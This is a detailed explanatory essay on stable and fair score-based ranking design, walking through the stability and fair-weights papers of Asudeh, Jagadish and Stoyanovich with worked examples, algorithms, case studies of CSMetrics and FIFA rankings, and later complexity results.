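# Stable and Fair Ranking Design in the Work of Stoyanovich, Asudeh and Jagadish

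## How the choice of weights decides a ranking

A score-based ranking orders people, institutions or products by a single number, most often a weighted sum of their attributes. University league tables and the ATP's tennis rankings work this way. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking*, distinguish such rankings from learned ones, in which a model infers the order from past examples. They illustrate the score-based kind with an admissions officer who adds up each applicant's school grades, verbal test score and mathematics test score, all on a scale of 1 to 5, and interviews the applicants with the highest totals. The officer chooses to weight the three equally, and nothing in the applicants' files requires this.

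A learning algorithm can sometimes choose the weights, but only where good records of outcomes exist. Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues (2019) observe in *Designing Fair Ranking Schemes* that no ground truth is available for tennis players, research proposals or academic departments, so designers pick weights by judgement. Admissions have a similar problem. A university presumably cares about how its students fare in the long run, but Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues (2017) point out in the preprint of the same paper that nobody can tune this year's formula on the careers of students admitted thirty years ago.

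Designers often choose weights by loose judgement. FIFA's formula for national football teams once gave the current year's results a weight of 1 and those of the three previous years weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, from newest to oldest. In *MithraRanking*, Guan, Asudeh and colleagues (2019) suggest that 0.98, 0.51, 0.29 and 0.192 would probably have suited the designers equally well, and that the designers chose round numbers because they are more intuitive. Yet small changes in the weights can move some teams. U.S. News used to change its university weights slightly from year to year, which led critics to wonder whether it was tuning the result. It did not change them for the 2026 edition, according to WHDH's *MIT, Harvard in the top 5 of U.S. News 2026 Best Colleges*.

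When weights can be chosen freely, people can also use them to get a particular outcome while hiding that aim. Yang, Stoyanovich and colleagues (2018), in *A Nutritional Label for Rankings*, warn that a ranking is easy to manipulate if small changes in method change it drastically. The fairness paper describes an older case, in which admissions offices added family ties to alumni to their criteria, and weighted them heavily, to limit the number of Jewish students.

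*On Obtaining Stable Rankings* (2018) measures how much of the space of possible weights yields a given ranking. Its companion, *Designing Fair Ranking Schemes* (2019), finds the nearest weights whose ranking meets a fairness constraint, such as a minimum number of women near the top. Abolfazl Asudeh, then at the University of Michigan and now director of the InDeX Lab at the University of Illinois Chicago, is first author of both. H. V. Jagadish of Michigan and Julia Stoyanovich of New York University co-wrote both papers, with Gerome Miklau joining them on stability and Gautam Das on fairness. The stability paper was published first, in the *Proceedings of the VLDB Endowment*, and the fairness paper followed at the SIGMOD conference. But the fairness preprint appeared in December 2017, before the stability preprint in April 2018, and the stability paper credits the fairness paper with the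 geometric idea both use.

### Weights as directions

Both papers start from a fixed table of n items with d numerical attributes, arranged so that larger values are better. A scoring function gives item t the score

w₁·t[1] + w₂·t[2] + … + w_d·t[d],

where t[1] is the item's value on the first attribute, and so on. The list of non-negative weights is the weight vector. Sorting the items by score produces the ranking.

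The table stays fixed throughout, though an item can also change rank because its own data change. Campbell and Moskovitch (2026) study that case in *Local Stability of Rankings*. In their invented table of computer science departments, the leader drops to third if it has four fewer systems publications. In the stability paper, Asudeh and colleagues set such changes aside because they tend to be local, breaking what was in effect a tie, whereas a new weight vector can reorder the whole list.

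Weights can be compared only after the attributes' scales are chosen, because multiplying an attribute by ten affects the ranking exactly as multiplying its weight by ten would. The stability paper assumes values between 0 and 1 with equal variance, although its algorithms work without that assumption. A weighted sum can also include nonlinear terms. For example, a designer who wants a squared term can add the square as an extra attribute. CSMetrics, a ranking of computer science institutions, multiplies powers of two citation measures, and Guan and colleagues turn its formula into a weighted sum by taking logarithms.

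With two attributes, the problem can be drawn in the plane. Each item is a point, and the weight vector gives the direction of a ray from the origin. An item's score is the distance from the origin to the point's perpendicular projection onto the ray, multiplied by the length of the weight vector, so items that project farther along the ray score higher.

The length of the weight vector is the same for every item, so only its direction affects the order. Weights of 100 and 100 rank the items exactly as weights of 1 and 1 do. Both papers therefore measure the distance between two scoring functions as the angle between their weight vectors, called the angular distance. This angle is 0° between x + y and 100x + 100y, and 45° between x + y and x alone. Since no weight is negative, every ray lies between the two axes, from 0°, where only the first attribute counts, to 90°, where only the second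 does.

Now turn the ray from one axis to the other and watch a single pair of items. If one of them is at least as good on both attributes and better on one, it dominates the other, and no choice of weights can reverse their order. Otherwise each item leads on one attribute, and at exactly one angle their scores are equal. That angle is the pair's ordering exchange. To find it, set the two scores equal and solve for w₂/w₁, which is the tangent of the ray's angle:

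θ = arctan( (t′[1] − t[1]) / (t[2] − t′[2]) ),

measured from the first attribute's axis. If one item dominates the other, the formula yields no angle strictly between 0° and 90°. The papers do much of their work in an equivalent picture, the dual space, where each item becomes the line t[1]x₁ + t[2]x₂ = 1 and the ordering exchange of two items is the ray through the point where their lines cross.

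No pair of items changes places between one exchange and the next, so all the weight vectors in that slice of the quarter circle give the same ranking. That slice is the ranking's region.

### Five candidates for a job

The stability paper works with a small example. A personnel department wants to rank five candidates on aptitude and experience, both already on a common scale:

| Candidate | Aptitude | Experience | Score with weights 1 and 1 |
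|---|---|---|---|
| t2 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 1.48 |
| t4 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 1.38 |
| t3 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 1.36 |
| t5 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 1.35 |
| t1 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 1.34 |

Equal weights correspond to a ray at 45° and give the order t2, t4, t3, t5, t1. In this table, candidates with more aptitude always have less experience, so no candidate dominates another and each of the ten pairs has an ordering exchange. For t3 and t4, the fraction is (0.70 − 0.58) / (0.78 − 0.68) = 1.2, which gives an angle of 50.19°. The ten exchanges divide the quarter circle into eleven regions. The next table follows the ray from the aptitude axis to the experience axis and gives experience's share of the total weight at each exchange.

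| Angle | Pair that swaps | Experience's share of the weight | Ranking from there on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (start) | 0% | t2, t4, t1, t3, t5 |
| 35.54° | t1, t3 | 41.7% | t2, t4, t3, t1, t5 |
| 42.27° | t1, t5 | 47.6% | t2, t4, t3, t5, t1 |
| 50.19° | t3, t4 | 54.5% | t2, t3, t4, t5, t1 |
| 50.53° | t4, t5 | 54.8% | t2, t3, t5, t4, t1 |
| 51.34° | t3, t5 | 55.6% | t2, t5, t3, t4, t1 |
| 60.46° | t2, t5 | 63.8% | t5, t2, t3, t4, t1 |
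| 62.53° | t2, t3 | 65.8% | t5, t3, t2, t4, t1 |
| 66.80° | t1, t4 | 70.0% | t5, t3, t2, t1, t4 |
| 73.30° | t1, t2 | 76.9% | t5, t3, t1, t2, t4 |
| 77.01° | t2, t4 | 81.3% | t5, t3, t1, t4, t2 |

(The paper's text names t1 and t4 as the pair whose exchange lies closest to the experience axis. Its own data give t2 and t4.)

Three of the exchanges fall within about one degree of each other, just past 50°. A department that gives experience 54% of the weight ranks t4 second and t5 fourth. At 56%, they trade places. The candidates involved have scores only 0.03 apart at equal weights, but a department with two jobs to fill would hire t4 in the first case and t5 in the second. Few personnel officers could say why experience deserves 56% and not 54%.

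Other parts of the result are much less sensitive to the choice of weights. Candidate t2 stays first until experience gets nearly 64% of the weight, and t1, t3 and t4 never come first, whatever the weights.

### The ray sweep

Ten angles are easy to compute by hand, but for thousands of items both papers use an algorithm called the ray sweep, which goes through the exchanges in order and updates the ranking at each one.

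The sweep saves work by considering only pairs of items that are adjacent in the current ranking. This is enough because, just before two items tie, no third item can have a score between theirs unless it is about to join the same tie. The algorithm sorts the items once, at the starting angle, then computes the exchanges of adjacent pairs and stores them in a heap, a data structure that quickly returns its smallest entry. It then repeatedly removes the exchange with the smallest angle, swaps the two items, and adds the exchanges of newly adjacent pairs if those exchanges lie ahead of the ray.

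For the five candidates, the order at 0° is t2, t4, t1, t3, t5, and the heap starts with four exchanges, at 35.54°, 51.34°, 66.80° and 77.01°. The first swap puts t3 ahead of t1. This creates two new pairs of neighbours: t4 and t3, which exchange at 50.19°, and t1 and t5, which exchange at 42.27°. The exchange at 42.27° is the next event, and the algorithm would have missed it without the new-neighbour step. That swap gives the order that equal weights produce, which holds until 50.19°.

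That second swap also makes t3 and t5 neighbours again. They were adjacent at the start, so their exchange at 51.34° is already in the heap. The pseudocode in Asudeh and colleagues' technical report on stability checks only whether a new exchange lies ahead of the ray. A program that followed it exactly would add this pair to the heap twice and, at 51.34°, swap the two candidates and then swap them back. An implementation therefore needs to check for duplicates.

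At each stop, the stability version records the width of the region that the ray has just crossed. The fairness version tests whether the new ranking satisfies the constraint and records the angles at which the answer changes. The 2017 preprint on fairness used a simpler sweep that computed and sorted the exchanges of all pairs before starting; the published version uses the heap.

### More items and more attributes

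A list of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and with two attributes each pair has at most one exchange. Changing the weights can therefore produce at most n(n − 1)/2 + 1 of the n! possible rankings. For five candidates, that is at most 11 of 120.

Dominance usually lowers the count further. In the fairness paper, Asudeh and colleagues ran the sweep on COMPAS, which contains records on 6,889 people from an investigation of criminal risk scores. With 4,000 records and two attributes, they found around 400,000 exchanges. They compared this with an upper bound of n², or 16 million, where n is the number of records. There are just under 8 million pairs, so roughly one pair in twenty had an exchange. The sweep takes time proportional to n² log n, plus the time for the fairness tests, and finished within 80 seconds even on the largest set they tried.

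With three or more attributes the picture changes. Two items tie wherever

(t[1] − t′[1])·w₁ + … + (t[d] − t′[d])·w_d = 0,

and this equation no longer picks out a single ray. With three attributes it describes a plane through the origin, and with more it describes a hyperplane, the flat surface that has one dimension fewer than the space around it. Take two items with values (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 1), an example from the fairness paper. Their exchange is the plane w₁ + 2w₂ − 2w₃ = 0: the second item ranks higher when w₁ + 2w₂ exceeds 2w₃, and the first when it falls short.

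The ranking regions are now cones with flat sides. Each ranking still has exactly one region, as the technical report on stability proves. Any two separate regions have at least one exchange hyperplane between them. The pair of items belonging to that hyperplane is in one order on one side and in the opposite order on the other, so the two regions must give different rankings.

The number of regions grows quickly with the number of attributes. The 2017 preprint bounds it at the order of n^(2(d−1)), which is n² for two attributes and n⁴ for three; the stability paper gives a looser bound of n^(2d). Dominance also reduces the count less as attributes are added, because an item must match or beat another on every attribute to dominate it. In the fairness paper's experiment with three attributes, hyperplanes were added one at a time. The first 50 produced fewer than 200 regions, and the first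 250 produced more than 5,000. A hundred items can have 4,950 such hyperplanes.

Designers seldom use more than a handful of attributes, because people find it hard to choose weights for many at once. But even three attributes rule out the simple sweep, because a ray in three dimensions can turn in more than one direction, so the exchanges no longer come in a single order.

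## How much of the weight space supports a ranking

Some of the five candidates' eleven rankings hold over a wide slice of the quarter circle, and others over less than one degree. In the stability paper, Asudeh and colleagues turn that width into a score. The stability of a ranking r is

S(r) = vol(region of r) / vol(allowed weight space).

With two attributes the volume is an angle, and with three it is an area on the surface of a sphere. The stability S(r) is also the probability of getting exactly the ranking r when a weight vector is picked at random from the allowed space, with every direction equally likely.

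The equal-weights ranking holds from 42.27° to 50.19°, so its stability is 7.92/90, or 0.088. The most stable ranking (t2, t4, t1, t3, t5) holds from 0° to 35.54° and has a stability of 0.395.

Stability is a property of a ranking on a given dataset, not of a weight vector. Departments that give experience 50% and 54% of the weight get the same ranking and therefore the same stability, even though the second is only half a percentage point from the next exchange. The nearest fair weights usually lie even closer to an exchange. The dataset matters because every new item brings new exchanges. A sixth applicant could cut an existing region into smaller pieces but could never enlarge it.

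### Consumers and producers

The measure is meant for both consumers and producers of rankings. A consumer can use it to see how much of the weight space produces a published ranking. If only a very small part does, the producer may have searched for weights that gave a desired result. A producer wants to publish a stable ranking while using sensible weights. Producers therefore first define a region of interest, either as a cone around a preferred weight vector or through inequalities such as w₂ ≤ w₁, and compute stability as the share of that region that produces the ranking.

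The choice of region can greatly change which ranking is most stable and how stable it is. Asudeh and colleagues imagine a personnel officer who thinks aptitude should count about twice as much as experience and accepts any ratio within 20% of 2. They suppose that the officer will see several rankings in this range, but with their own five candidates it runs from 22.6° to 32.0° and contains only one. That ranking has stability 0.395 over the whole quarter circle and 1 within this range. If the officer instead accepts everything within 18° of equal weights, a different order, t2, t5, t3, t4, t1, becomes the most stable, with a stability of about 0.25.

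### Computing stability

With two attributes, one pass down the list is enough to check a ranking, because each pair of neighbours limits the angle. In the equal-weights order, t2 stays ahead of t4 below 77.01°, t4 ahead of t3 below 50.19°, t3 ahead of t5 below 51.34°, and t5 ahead of t1 above 42.27°. The tightest limits, 42.27° and 50.19°, are the edges of the region. If the limits contradict each other, or an item is ranked directly below one it dominates, no weights produce the ranking. The scan took 0.12 seconds on 100,000 diamonds from the catalogue of Blue Nile, an online retailer. To find the most stable ranking, a producer needs the full ray sweep.

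With more attributes, each pair of neighbours restricts the weights to one side of a hyperplane, and the ranking's cone is where these half-spaces overlap. The half-spaces are still easy to list, but computing the exact volume of a polyhedron is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a class of counting problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. The stability paper relies on this general result, which leaves open whether the particular cones that rankings produce might be easier to measure. In *The General Stability of Ranking*, Chen and Jagadish (2026) prove that these cones are also hard to measure when the number of attributes can grow. They construct items for which computing the stability of one ranking amounts to counting the ways to complete a partial order, a problem known to be #P-complete.

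Both groups therefore estimate stability by sampling. Drawing the angles themselves at random would not work beyond two attributes, because the resulting directions bunch together in one part of the sphere. Instead, the sampler draws one number per attribute from a standard normal distribution, takes absolute values and scales the result to length 1. The joint density of independent normal draws depends only on the distance from the origin, so every direction is equally likely. If a share m of N sampled weight vectors gives the ranking in question, the margin of error is

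e = Z·√(m(1 − m)/N),

where Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a stability of 0.088 and 10,000 draws, that is about ±0.006.

Sampling the whole weight space and discarding draws outside the region of interest is simple, but inefficient when the region is narrow. For the 1.8° cone that Asudeh and colleagues use in their study of FIFA's rankings, it would discard about 9,500 draws for each one kept. They instead sample directly inside the cone by drawing an angle from the central ray, with probability proportional to the size of the ring of directions at that angle, and then picking a random direction around the ray.

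Producers also need to find stable rankings they have not yet seen. One of the paper's algorithms starts with the whole region of interest as one piece and repeatedly cuts the largest piece along an exchange hyperplane that crosses it. Cutting never makes a piece bigger, so when no hyperplane crosses the largest piece, that piece is the region of the most stable ranking. The algorithm can stop there and resume if the user wants the next one. This saves little work when all the regions are tiny, and with 10,000 items a single call took up to several thousand seconds.

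The other algorithm draws weight vectors at random, ranks the items for each and counts how often each ranking appears. A ranking with stability S takes 1/S draws on average to appear for the first time, so the algorithm finds common rankings quickly but can miss rare ones.

### Large datasets and the top k

For long lists, the stability of a complete ranking is close to zero for any choice of weights. In the diamond data with two attributes, the stability of the equal-weights ranking fell from around 10⁻² for 100 items to below 10⁻⁶ for 100,000. With three attributes, it was near zero even for 100 items.

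Most readers of a long list care only about its top. A company inviting ten people to interview needs the right set of ten, while a student applying to colleges may also care about their order. Asudeh and colleagues therefore also define stability for the top k, as the share of the allowed weight space that produces the same set or the same ordered list. In the five-candidate example, the top-2 set is {t2, t4} from 0° to 50.19°, so its stability is 0.558, even though the full ranking changes twice in that range.

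The tallying algorithm handles this case by counting sets or short lists instead of complete rankings. The cutting algorithm cannot, because many separate regions share the same top k. In the experiments, the stability of the most stable ordered top 10 barely fell as the diamond dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 items, but adding attributes lowered it. With 5,000 draws, the method took about an hour on a million flight records from the US Department of Transportation.

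A stable top k can leave out items that are best on one attribute. Take five items with values (1, 0), (0.99, 0.99), (0.98, 0.98), (0.97, 0.97) and (0, 1). The first and last each lead on one attribute, and no other item dominates them. Yet the middle three form the top-3 set over 96% of the quarter circle.

### Two published rankings

In its logarithmic form, the CSMetrics formula gives measured citations a weight of α and predicted citations a weight of 1 − α, with α = 0.3 as the default. Asudeh and colleagues found that varying α produces 336 different rankings of the top 100 institutions under the default setting, well below the upper limit of about 5,000. The published ranking has a stability of 0.0032, which makes it the 108th most stable. It holds only while α stays within a range about 0.003 wide.

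The most stable ranking covers about 2% of the weight space. It moves Cornell into the top 10 in place of Toronto, and Northeastern from 40th to 35th. But its weights (α = 0.608) are far from the default, so the CSMetrics team might well reject it. There are 22 rankings within 3.6° of the default, and the most stable of those also has Cornell in the top 10.

The published ranking is about as stable as the average one. The average stability of the 336 rankings is 1/336, or 0.0030, and the published one is slightly above that and in the most stable third. Within the narrow region, it takes up about 4% of the space, slightly below the average of 4.5%. The study shows that a small change in α would have altered the list, but so would a small change from most other values CSMetrics could have chosen.

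The second study examines FIFA's old formula, which gave a weight to each of four years. Asudeh and colleagues looked for the 100 most stable rankings of the top 100 teams, considering only weights with a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 to FIFA's. The published ranking was not among them. It placed Tunisia above Mexico, and the most stable ranking reversed the two. The researchers concluded that FIFA should not rely on such an unstable ranking for decisions such as World Cup seeding.

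This evidence is weaker than the evidence for CSMetrics. With four attributes, even a narrow cone contains many rankings, so it may not be unusual for a ranking to fall outside the 100 most stable. The order near that cut-off is also uncertain. The 100th most stable ranking has a stability of at most 1%, and with 10,000 draws the margin of error is then about a fifth of the estimate or more.

FIFA no longer uses the formula. FIFA's Council approved a replacement in June 2018, and the first ranking under it came out that August, according to FIFA's *France on top as new Ranking formula introduced* (2018). The new system is based on the Elo method from chess. After each match, a team gains or loses points according to the result, the expected result and the importance of the match, which ranges from 5 for some friendlies to 60 for the late rounds of a World Cup. People still chose the importance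 values, but the score is no longer a weighted sum of four yearly figures, so the 2018 analysis does not apply to it.

### Giving credit for small changes

Exact stability treats a swap between the last two items and a change of winner alike, since both produce a different ranking. Asudeh and colleagues acknowledge this in their closing remarks and suggest tolerating minor changes. Chen and Jagadish now offer a way to do so, which they call general stability. It is the average, over all allowed weight vectors w, of

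e^(−dist(r, r_w)),

where r is the ranking under test, r_w is the ranking that w produces, and dist is a measure of distance that the user chooses. An identical ranking earns a credit of 1, and the credit shrinks as the distance grows. If every difference counts as infinitely far, the formula reduces to exact stability.

Kendall's tau, a standard distance, is the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. With this distance, the equal-weights ranking of the five candidates scores 0.18 instead of 0.088. Chen and Jagadish more often use a version called K₀.₅, in which each position counts half as much as the one above it. The same ranking scores 0.88 with K₀.₅, because most of the changes near 45° involve the lower positions.

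Their tests on real data show that the measures can differ widely. They ranked 30 universities on eight attributes with equal weights, then drew two million other weight vectors. Only ten reproduced the full ranking, giving an exact stability of 0.000005, but general stability under K₀.₅ was 0.9933. Across 420 rankings from seven data sources, the correlation between exact stability and each of three alternatives was between 0.25 and 0.28, so the measures often differ on which rankings are more stable.

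A score of 0.9933 does not mean 99% agreement, because no ranking can score below about 0.32 under K₀.₅. Among the five candidates, the order at the experience end of the quarter circle scores 0.68 even though it puts t2 last instead of first. For the 30 universities, a plain count is easier to interpret. The same five stayed in the top five in 69.3% of draws.

The top-k version of exact stability has the same all-or-nothing problem. With 500 universities from the QS rankings and small changes to equal weights, only 7.05% of draws kept exactly the same top 100, but on average 98.36 of the original 100 remained. Chen and Jagadish's remedy is more transparent here. If the distance is −log q, where q is the share of the original top k that remains, general stability is the average of q.

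The lower limit on credit does make computation faster. Exact stability can require very many draws because almost all of them score zero. Under K₀.₅, every draw scores above zero, and the number needed does not grow with the number of items or attributes. On data from the UN's poverty index, exact queries took tens of minutes and K₀.₅ queries took less than a millisecond.

Chen and Jagadish accept that no single distance measure suits every user, so somebody must also choose the measure. A producer who wants a ranking to look robust could try several and report the most flattering one.

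### Scales and uniform weights

All versions of the measure count every weight vector in the region of interest equally, even those at its edge, and exclude vectors just outside it. Few producers have such clear-cut views about which weights are acceptable.

Stability also depends on the attributes' scales. Doubling the experience column in the five-candidate table does not change which rankings are possible, but it moves every exchange towards the aptitude axis. The share of the ranking t2, t4, t1, t3, t5 drops from 0.395 to 0.22, and t5, t3, t1, t4, t2 becomes the most stable ranking, with a share of 0.28. The change of units therefore moves t2 from first to last in the most stable ranking.

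Asudeh and colleagues note that their assumption of equal variance makes the measure more meaningful. Their own example does not meet this assumption because aptitude varies more than experience. With equal variances, the original winner is still the most stable, but its stability is 0.26. Normalising gives everyone a common convention, though it cannot establish that a standard deviation of aptitude is worth the same as one of experience, which is itself a judgement about weights.

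### Low stability and cherry-picking

The paper says only that a small region "may suggest" a producer engineered the ranking, and this caution is justified. To judge this, a consumer needs to know how stable a ranking would be if the producer had chosen the weights innocently. For CSMetrics, the paper uses a baseline of 1/336, which treats every ranking as equally likely. Randomly chosen weights would fall in wide regions more often than in narrow ones, so the expected stability is higher than this baseline. For the five candidates, the expected stability is 0.21, compared with a plain average of 0.09.

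A more informative measure is how often a random choice of weights would do no better. In the five-candidate example, rankings with a stability of 0.088 or less cover 36% of the quarter circle. The ranking's stability is therefore no reason to fault a department that chose equal weights for their simplicity.

A highly stable ranking may still have been manipulated. A producer could use the algorithms that list stable rankings to publish the first one that favours a preferred item. Rankings can also be manipulated without changing the weights. According to FIFA's account of its 2018 reform, teams could influence their position under the old formula by avoiding friendly matches. This was possible because the formula averaged points, and analysing its four yearly weights would not have revealed the problem.

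### Earlier measures

Similar ideas predate the measure that the stability paper calls "a novel notion". *SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) introduced a method for group decisions that doesn't require anyone to state weights. It gives each option an acceptability index, which measures how much of the weight space would make that option the best. Three years later, *SMAA-2* extended the analysis from first place to every rank. Measured by angle, t2 has an acceptability of 0.67 for first place and t5 has 0.33. These figures describe single items, and a full set of them does not determine how often any complete ranking occurs.

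Mohamed Soliman, Ihab Ilyas, Davide Martinenghi and Marco Tagliasacchi presented a closer precedent at the SIGMOD conference in 2011. In *Ranking with uncertain scoring functions*, Martinenghi (2011) describes its "likelihood" measure as the probability of getting the same ordering, down to a chosen depth, when the weights are uniformly random. This is nearly the same as stability, and the depth limit corresponds to the ordered top k. The main difference is that likelihood spreads probability evenly over weights that sum to 1 rather than over angles. The equal-weights ranking of the candidates has a likelihood of 0.069 and a stability of 0.088. Soliman et al. also searched for the most probable ordering and used random sampling for three or more attributes.

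Soliman and colleagues used "stability" differently, to mean how far a given weight vector can move before the ranking changes. That measure does separate the two departments that gave experience 50% and 54% of the weight, since the first is about 0.034 from the nearest change and the second about 0.008. *Global Immutable Region Computation* (Zhang, Mouratidis and Pang, 2014) also studies how sensitive a top-k result is to its weights, by computing the whole region in which the result stays the same.

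The 2018 paper cites none of these. Its claim to novelty holds up better in the narrower form found in its discussion of related work, where Asudeh and colleagues say they know of no earlier method that finds the stable rankings within a range of acceptable scoring functions. Campbell and Moskovitch later applied the same kind of ratio to changes in the data, using sampling to estimate what share of the reasonable changes to a single item's attributes would leave its position stable.

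## Finding the nearest weights that satisfy a fairness constraint

The fairness paper starts from a dataset, a fairness constraint and a proposed weight vector. The task is to find the closest weight vector, by angular distance, whose ranking meets the constraint, or to report that none exists.

Asudeh and colleagues illustrate the task with a hypothetical admissions officer who gives equal weight to school grades and SAT scores and takes the top 500 applicants. The officer wants at least 200 women among them but gets 150. The formula does not include gender, but women scored about 25 points lower than men on the SAT in 2014. After a few tries, the officer might settle on weights of 0.55 for grades and 0.45 for the SAT, which turns the weight vector by 5.7°. Because the example is hypothetical, it is not evidence that such a small change would admit 50 more women.

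The officer has some reason to accept the change, because equal weights were a rough choice and both measures predict imperfectly how students will do. The officer can also reject the suggestion and propose something else.

In the paper's experiments, a ranking is fair if a protected group's share of the top k stays within set limits, usually near its share of the whole dataset. This is group fairness, whereas individual fairness requires treating similar people similarly.

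The algorithms do not depend on this definition. They pass each ranking to a fairness oracle, a procedure that returns yes or no, and use only the answer. An oracle could check several overlapping groups at once, or the share of women at every point down the list. Asudeh and colleagues note that their methods can engineer rankings to meet constraints other than fairness, so a producer could also use them for manipulation, for example with an oracle that checks whether the producer's own university makes the top ten.

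### The five candidates with a constraint

Suppose t3 and t5 belong to a protected group, and the personnel department has two jobs to fill and wants t3 or t5, or both, in the top two. Equal weights don't satisfy this constraint, because t2 and t4 take the top two places at every angle below 50.19°. From 50.19° to 90°, the top two always include t3 or t5.

The nearest fair weights are therefore about 0.455 for aptitude and 0.545 for experience, 5.19° from the proposal. Under the original equal weights, the combined score of the two selected candidates falls only slightly, from 2.86 to 2.84.

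Other proposed weights need larger changes. A department that cared only about aptitude would have to rotate its weights by 50.19° and give experience more than half the total weight. Some constraints cannot be met. If t1 were the only protected candidate, no weights would satisfy the department's constraint, because t1 never ranks above third.

### Searching with two attributes

With two attributes, the ray sweep runs once, before anyone proposes weights. It stores the borders of the satisfactory regions, which are the parts of the quarter circle where every ranking satisfies the fairness constraint.

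For each proposal, a binary search finds the stored angles on either side of it. If the proposal lies in a satisfactory region, the program returns it unchanged. Otherwise it returns the nearer border. On the COMPAS data the search took about 30 microseconds, compared with 25 milliseconds to sort the records.

The published pseudocode for the search works only for proposals between the first and last stored angles. For the five candidates, those angles are 50.19°, stored as a start, and 90°, stored as an end. A program that followed the pseudocode exactly would wrongly accept equal weights (45°) as fair, so an implementation needs a separate check for proposals outside the stored range.

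### Searching with more attributes

With three or more attributes, the direct method divides the weight space along every exchange hyperplane. It adds the hyperplanes one at a time, using linear programming to find which regions each one cuts, and then tests one weight vector from each region for fairness. To answer a query, it has to find the point in each satisfactory region nearest the query weights and compare these points.

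A data structure called the arrangement tree saves time because most new hyperplanes miss most regions. Each node holds one hyperplane and has a branch for each side of it. If a new hyperplane misses the part of the space that a branch covers, the program skips everything below that branch. In 8,000 seconds, the program handled 1,200 hyperplanes with the tree and 250 without it, though even 1,200 may not be enough for a hundred items.

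For practical use, Asudeh and colleagues settle for an approximate answer. They divide the space into a grid of cells and store one satisfactory function for each:

1. For each cell, the program lists the hyperplanes that cross it and divides only that cell, stopping as soon as it finds a satisfactory function.
2. A cell with no satisfactory function gets the nearest one found elsewhere.
3. When a producer proposes unfair weights, the program looks up their cell and returns the stored function.

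If θ_opt is the distance from the proposal to the nearest satisfactory function, θ_app the distance to the one returned, and θ_r the diameter of a cell, then

θ_app ≤ θ_opt + 2θ_r.

One θ_r is there because the cell containing the true optimum may store a different function, up to a full diameter away. The other is there because the program measures distances from the centre of the proposal's cell rather than from the proposal itself. The proposal can be half a diameter from that centre, and this error can count twice.

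For three attributes and 40,000 cells, Asudeh and colleagues report a maximum excess of about 0.004°. Their formula gives about 1°, because each cell measures roughly half a degree from corner to corner. That would still be small compared with most of the changes in their experiments.

A more serious weakness of the guarantee is that the algorithms describe each weight vector by its angles and treat the exchanges as flat in those coordinates. Exchanges are flat in the weights but generally curved in the angles. The earlier example included the exchange w₁ + 2w₂ − 2w₃ = 0. If a weight vector is described by its direction between the first two axes and its elevation towards the third, the elevation on this exchange is 26.6° at a direction of 0° and 45° at 90°. At a direction of 45°, a straight line between those two points would give an elevation of 35.8°, but the correct value is 46.7°.

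Every stored function is still fair, because the program tests the ranking that each function produces. But the program can overlook satisfactory regions and return weights farther away than the bound allows. Scaling the weights to sum to 1 and working with them directly avoids this problem.

### How far the weights had to move

The main experiment ranked people in the COMPAS data on three attributes. The fairness constraint was that African Americans, who make up about half the dataset, could be at most 60% of the top 30%. Of 100 random weight vectors, 52 already satisfied the constraint. For the other 48, the program found weights that satisfied it, all within 0.6 radians of the original weights and 38 of them within 0.4.

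The search covers the whole weight space, so it should repair every proposal if a fair ranking exists. The distances are therefore more informative than the success rate, and some are large. With two attributes, a turn of 0.4 radians from equal weights gives a split of about 71 to 29, and 0.6 radians gives 84 to 16. An admissions officer who thought two criteria equally important would probably not consider either change minor.

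How far the weights must move depends on how closely the scoring attributes correlate with membership in the protected group. Asudeh and colleagues show this by ranking people on youth and number of juvenile offences. When they allowed at most 60 African Americans in the top 100, every weight vector was within 0.11 radians (about 6°) of a fair one. When they allowed at most 70 people aged 35 or under, only one fair region remained, within 0.31 radians of the juvenile-offences axis. Equal weights would have to turn by 27° to reach it, cutting youth's share of the total weight from 50% to 24%.

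Whether such limits protect a group depends on what a high rank leads to. A cap on African Americans makes sense if people near the top face harsher treatment. But the paper suggests that a high rank in this last example might bring priority for supportive services, in which case the cap would restrict their access to help. Zehlike and colleagues criticise research on fair ranking for rarely explaining why a dataset suits the fairness problem under study, and the criticism applies here.

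With three or more attributes, looking up an answer took less than 200 microseconds. Preparing the grid is much slower, so for large datasets the researchers prepare it on a sample. They took 1,000 of 1.3 million flight records, scored flights on taxi-in time and two kinds of delay, and limited each of four major airlines' share of the top 10% to at most 5% above its overall share. Preparation took 20 minutes, and every function stored in the grid also satisfied the constraint on the full data. The paper does not report how often arbitrary weights would have satisfied it, so the constraint may have been easy to meet.

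### Faster searches for top-k constraints

The exact search did not finish in any setting with three or more attributes. Cai (2025), in *Finding a Fair Scoring Function for Top-k Selection*, shows that part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem, even when the constraint only limits how many members of a group are in the top k.

The proof starts from a well-studied problem, deciding whether any three of n points in the plane lie on one line. Cai turns each point (x, y) into two items, (x, y, 1) and (−x, −y, −1), and adds one protected item at (0, 0, 0), which always scores zero. The weights describe a line. If a point is off the line, exactly one of its two items outscores the protected item; if it is on the line, both tie with it. The protected item can therefore reach the top n − 2 only if some line passes through at least three points. (Mirrored copies of the data cover lines that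 would need negative weights.)

Researchers widely believe that no algorithm can solve the three-point problem in substantially less than n² time. If so, the same limit applies to fair top-k selection with three or more attributes. Cai extends the result to any k that is a fixed share of the dataset and shows that loosening the fairness limits does not remove the worst-case difficulty. When the number of attributes can also grow, the problem is NP-hard.

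The proof does not rule out faster methods when k is small. One of Cai's algorithms moves between possible top-k sets that differ by a single item, so it need not track changes of order elsewhere in the list. For larger k, Cai uses mixed-integer programming, which has no good worst-case guarantee but often works well in practice.

| Data | Attributes | Speedup over the 2019 algorithms |
|---|---|---|
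| Indian engineering entrance exam, 384,977 students | 2 | more than 40 times |
| Same exam, weights within ±0.01 | 3 | 3,598 and 4,222 times |
| COMPAS, weights within ±0.001 | 6 | about 100,000 times |

With three and six attributes, the new algorithms ran on 64 processor threads and the old one on a single thread. In a separate test on the exam data, Cai measured a 47-fold gain from using 64 threads. Dividing the 4,222-fold speedup by 47 still leaves a speedup of about 90 times.

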